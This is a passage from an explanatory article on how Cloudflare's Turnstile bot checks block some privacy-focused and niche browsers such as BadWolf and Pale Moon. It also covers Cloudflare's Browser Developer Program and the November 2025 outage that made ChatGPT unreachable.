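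The post describes a failure in only one WebKitGTK browser, which doesn't support the developer's conclusion that Cloudflare had banned them all. Graphics readings also help expose bots on rented servers, so the evidence doesn't support the developer's other conclusion, that Cloudflare could only want them for tracking. The developer also found that Firefox passed, even with its anti-fingerprinting setting on, although the test page then reported that the browser was randomising its drawing results.

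After HypnoticOcelot shared the complaint on Hacker News, other people tried their own browsers. One passed with a heavily protected version of Firefox with WebGL turned off, and with Tor Browser, which tries to make all its users look alike. Another turned on Firefox's anti-fingerprinting setting on an Android phone and got the same error as BadWolf, though a milder privacy setting worked. On the Privacy Guides forum, in a thread also called *Cloudflare Turnstile requiring fingerprintable WebGL*, a user of the privacy-focused Mullvad Browser reported no trouble with any Cloudflare site. Another user there said the test still detected the false graphics information but didn't block everyone for it.

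These results make sense if Turnstile adds up several warning signs. For example, it might give a browser three points for false graphics information and three for a rare engine, and block anything that scores five or more. Firefox with false graphics information would pass with three points, while BadWolf would fail with six. The hidden graphics hardware would then have contributed to the block, as the developer thought, but not been enough to cause it on its own. Under this explanation, the phone that failed must have shown some other warning sign, which nobody identified.

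Cloudflare doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the complaint. ChatGPT's challenge program also reads graphics information, so BadWolf might have trouble with ChatGPT too, but the developer didn't mention it.

### Pale Moon and other small browsers

According to TechRadar's *Cloudflare admits security tool is blocking some challenger browsers*, Cloudflare admitted in March 2025 that its system was blocking some users of lesser-known browsers, including Pale Moon, an independent browser whose engine developed separately from Firefox's. BenFenner wrote in *Cloudflare Accused of Blocking Niche Browsers* that Cloudflare had fixed earlier problems within a week, but that this one had lasted more than six weeks. BenFenner also complained that Cloudflare was asking browser developers to sign broad non-disclosure agreements.

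Cloudflare started its Browser Developer Program on 18 August 2025. Cloudflare (2025) acknowledged that its checks can cause problems for legitimate browsers. It offered developers a direct contact and early notice of changes, and said it would test some of their browsers with its own releases. Developers must sign an agreement to join. According to a commenter in HypnoticOcelot's discussion, the maintainer of Cromite, a privacy-focused Android browser, refused because of a non-disclosure requirement.

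According to the announcement, Chrome, Safari, Firefox, Opera and Edge made up 94% of the browsers that received Cloudflare's challenges, and more than 100 others shared the remaining 6%. If that share still held in 2026, when Cloudflare showed 7.67 billion challenges a day, the smaller browsers would have received about 460 million a day, though some of those would have gone to bots posing as browsers.

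Pale Moon's trouble returned around 3 April 2026. A week later, Kand_in_Sky (2026) confirmed in *Cloudflare Verification Loop issues* that the check worked again, though it could take a while. Pale Moon's founder, who posts as Moonchild, believed that Cloudflare had only added an exception for the browser. Cloudflare's test page, which isn't supposed to contain such exceptions, still failed. On 20 April, Nuck-TH (2026) reported new failures in *CloudFlare discussion thread* and got through only after reloading the page many times.

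Forum members also discussed an explanation, apparently from Cloudflare, that Pale Moon lacked a WebGL field called "powerPreference", which lets a page ask for faster graphics or lower power use. Recent versions of Firefox had the field, but one member objected that it existed only in a draft of the WebGL standard. Pale Moon added it on 2 June "for web compatibility", according to the release notes in *Pale Moon 34.3* (2026). Even if the missing field didn't cause the failures, the episode shows how a bot test can pressure a browser's developers to copy its larger rivals.

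A missing field is a reasonable clue that a visitor is a bot, because a bad imitation of Firefox might lack it. But the same clue can make a test mistake a real Pale Moon browser for a bad imitation of Firefox. One forum member argued that bots are more likely to pose as Chrome, since a rare browser makes them stand out. That is true while rare browsers get no special treatment, but if Cloudflare let in every visitor that identified itself as Pale Moon, bots would start using the name.

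At a meeting on 21 April, Moonchild told Cloudflare that Pale Moon couldn't identify itself with a secret signal, because its code is public and bot makers would copy the signal. Cloudflare made no concrete commitments at the meeting. On 27 April, Moonchild wrote that nothing had changed and that Cloudflare didn't seem to be taking its program seriously.

The next day, one member said the check worked for most Pale Moon users, but forum members still couldn't explain the exceptions. In *Cloudflare Verification Loop issues*, Night Wing (2026) reported opening a site on a laptop from 2012, while a user in Romania with Windows 7 couldn't get past the check on the same site.

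Cloudflare's *Supported browsers*, updated in August 2026, lists custom and heavily modified engines under "limited support", along with old browsers. It recommends upgrading to a newer browser, which doesn't help someone whose unusual browser is already up to date. Cloudflare's *Challenge solve issues* lists detection errors among the causes of endless tests, and suggests turning off extensions and VPNs or trying another browser. OpenAI's login site has a copy of this help page. The advice may get someone into ChatGPT, but people who use these tools for privacy would have to give up some of that privacy.

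### When Cloudflare itself fails

Cloudflare's bot detection can also fail for everyone at once. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), traced the outage, which made ChatGPT unreachable, to a file used by the bot-detection system.

The file lists the traits that a machine-learning model uses to tell bots from people, and Cloudflare sends a new version to its servers every few minutes. It normally contained about 60 traits, and the servers could accept no more than 200. A database change filled the file with duplicates and pushed it over the limit, which crashed software that handles customers' traffic. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) saw from outside that Cloudflare's challenge components had disappeared from the responses.

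During the failure, visitors to many sites got an error page, and Turnstile failed to load. Some of Cloudflare's older servers kept working but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. A site that blocked scores below 30, for example, would have turned all of those visitors away.

Prince doesn't mention ChatGPT or OpenAI in his report, so it can't show which of these failures affected ChatGPT. Windows Central reported a request to unblock Cloudflare's challenge domain, which fits Turnstile's failure to load. Visitors could do nothing about it because the fault was on Cloudflare's side.

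ChatGPT's pages reach users through Cloudflare's network, so ChatGPT would still depend on Cloudflare even if OpenAI wrote the program that Buchodi decrypted or removed its hidden checks altogether.

The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and Cloudflare had restored everything by 17:06. Prince called it the company's worst outage since 2019. Three hours is about 0.03% of a year, so even with one such outage every year, the average user would lose much less access than someone whose browser fails the check every day.
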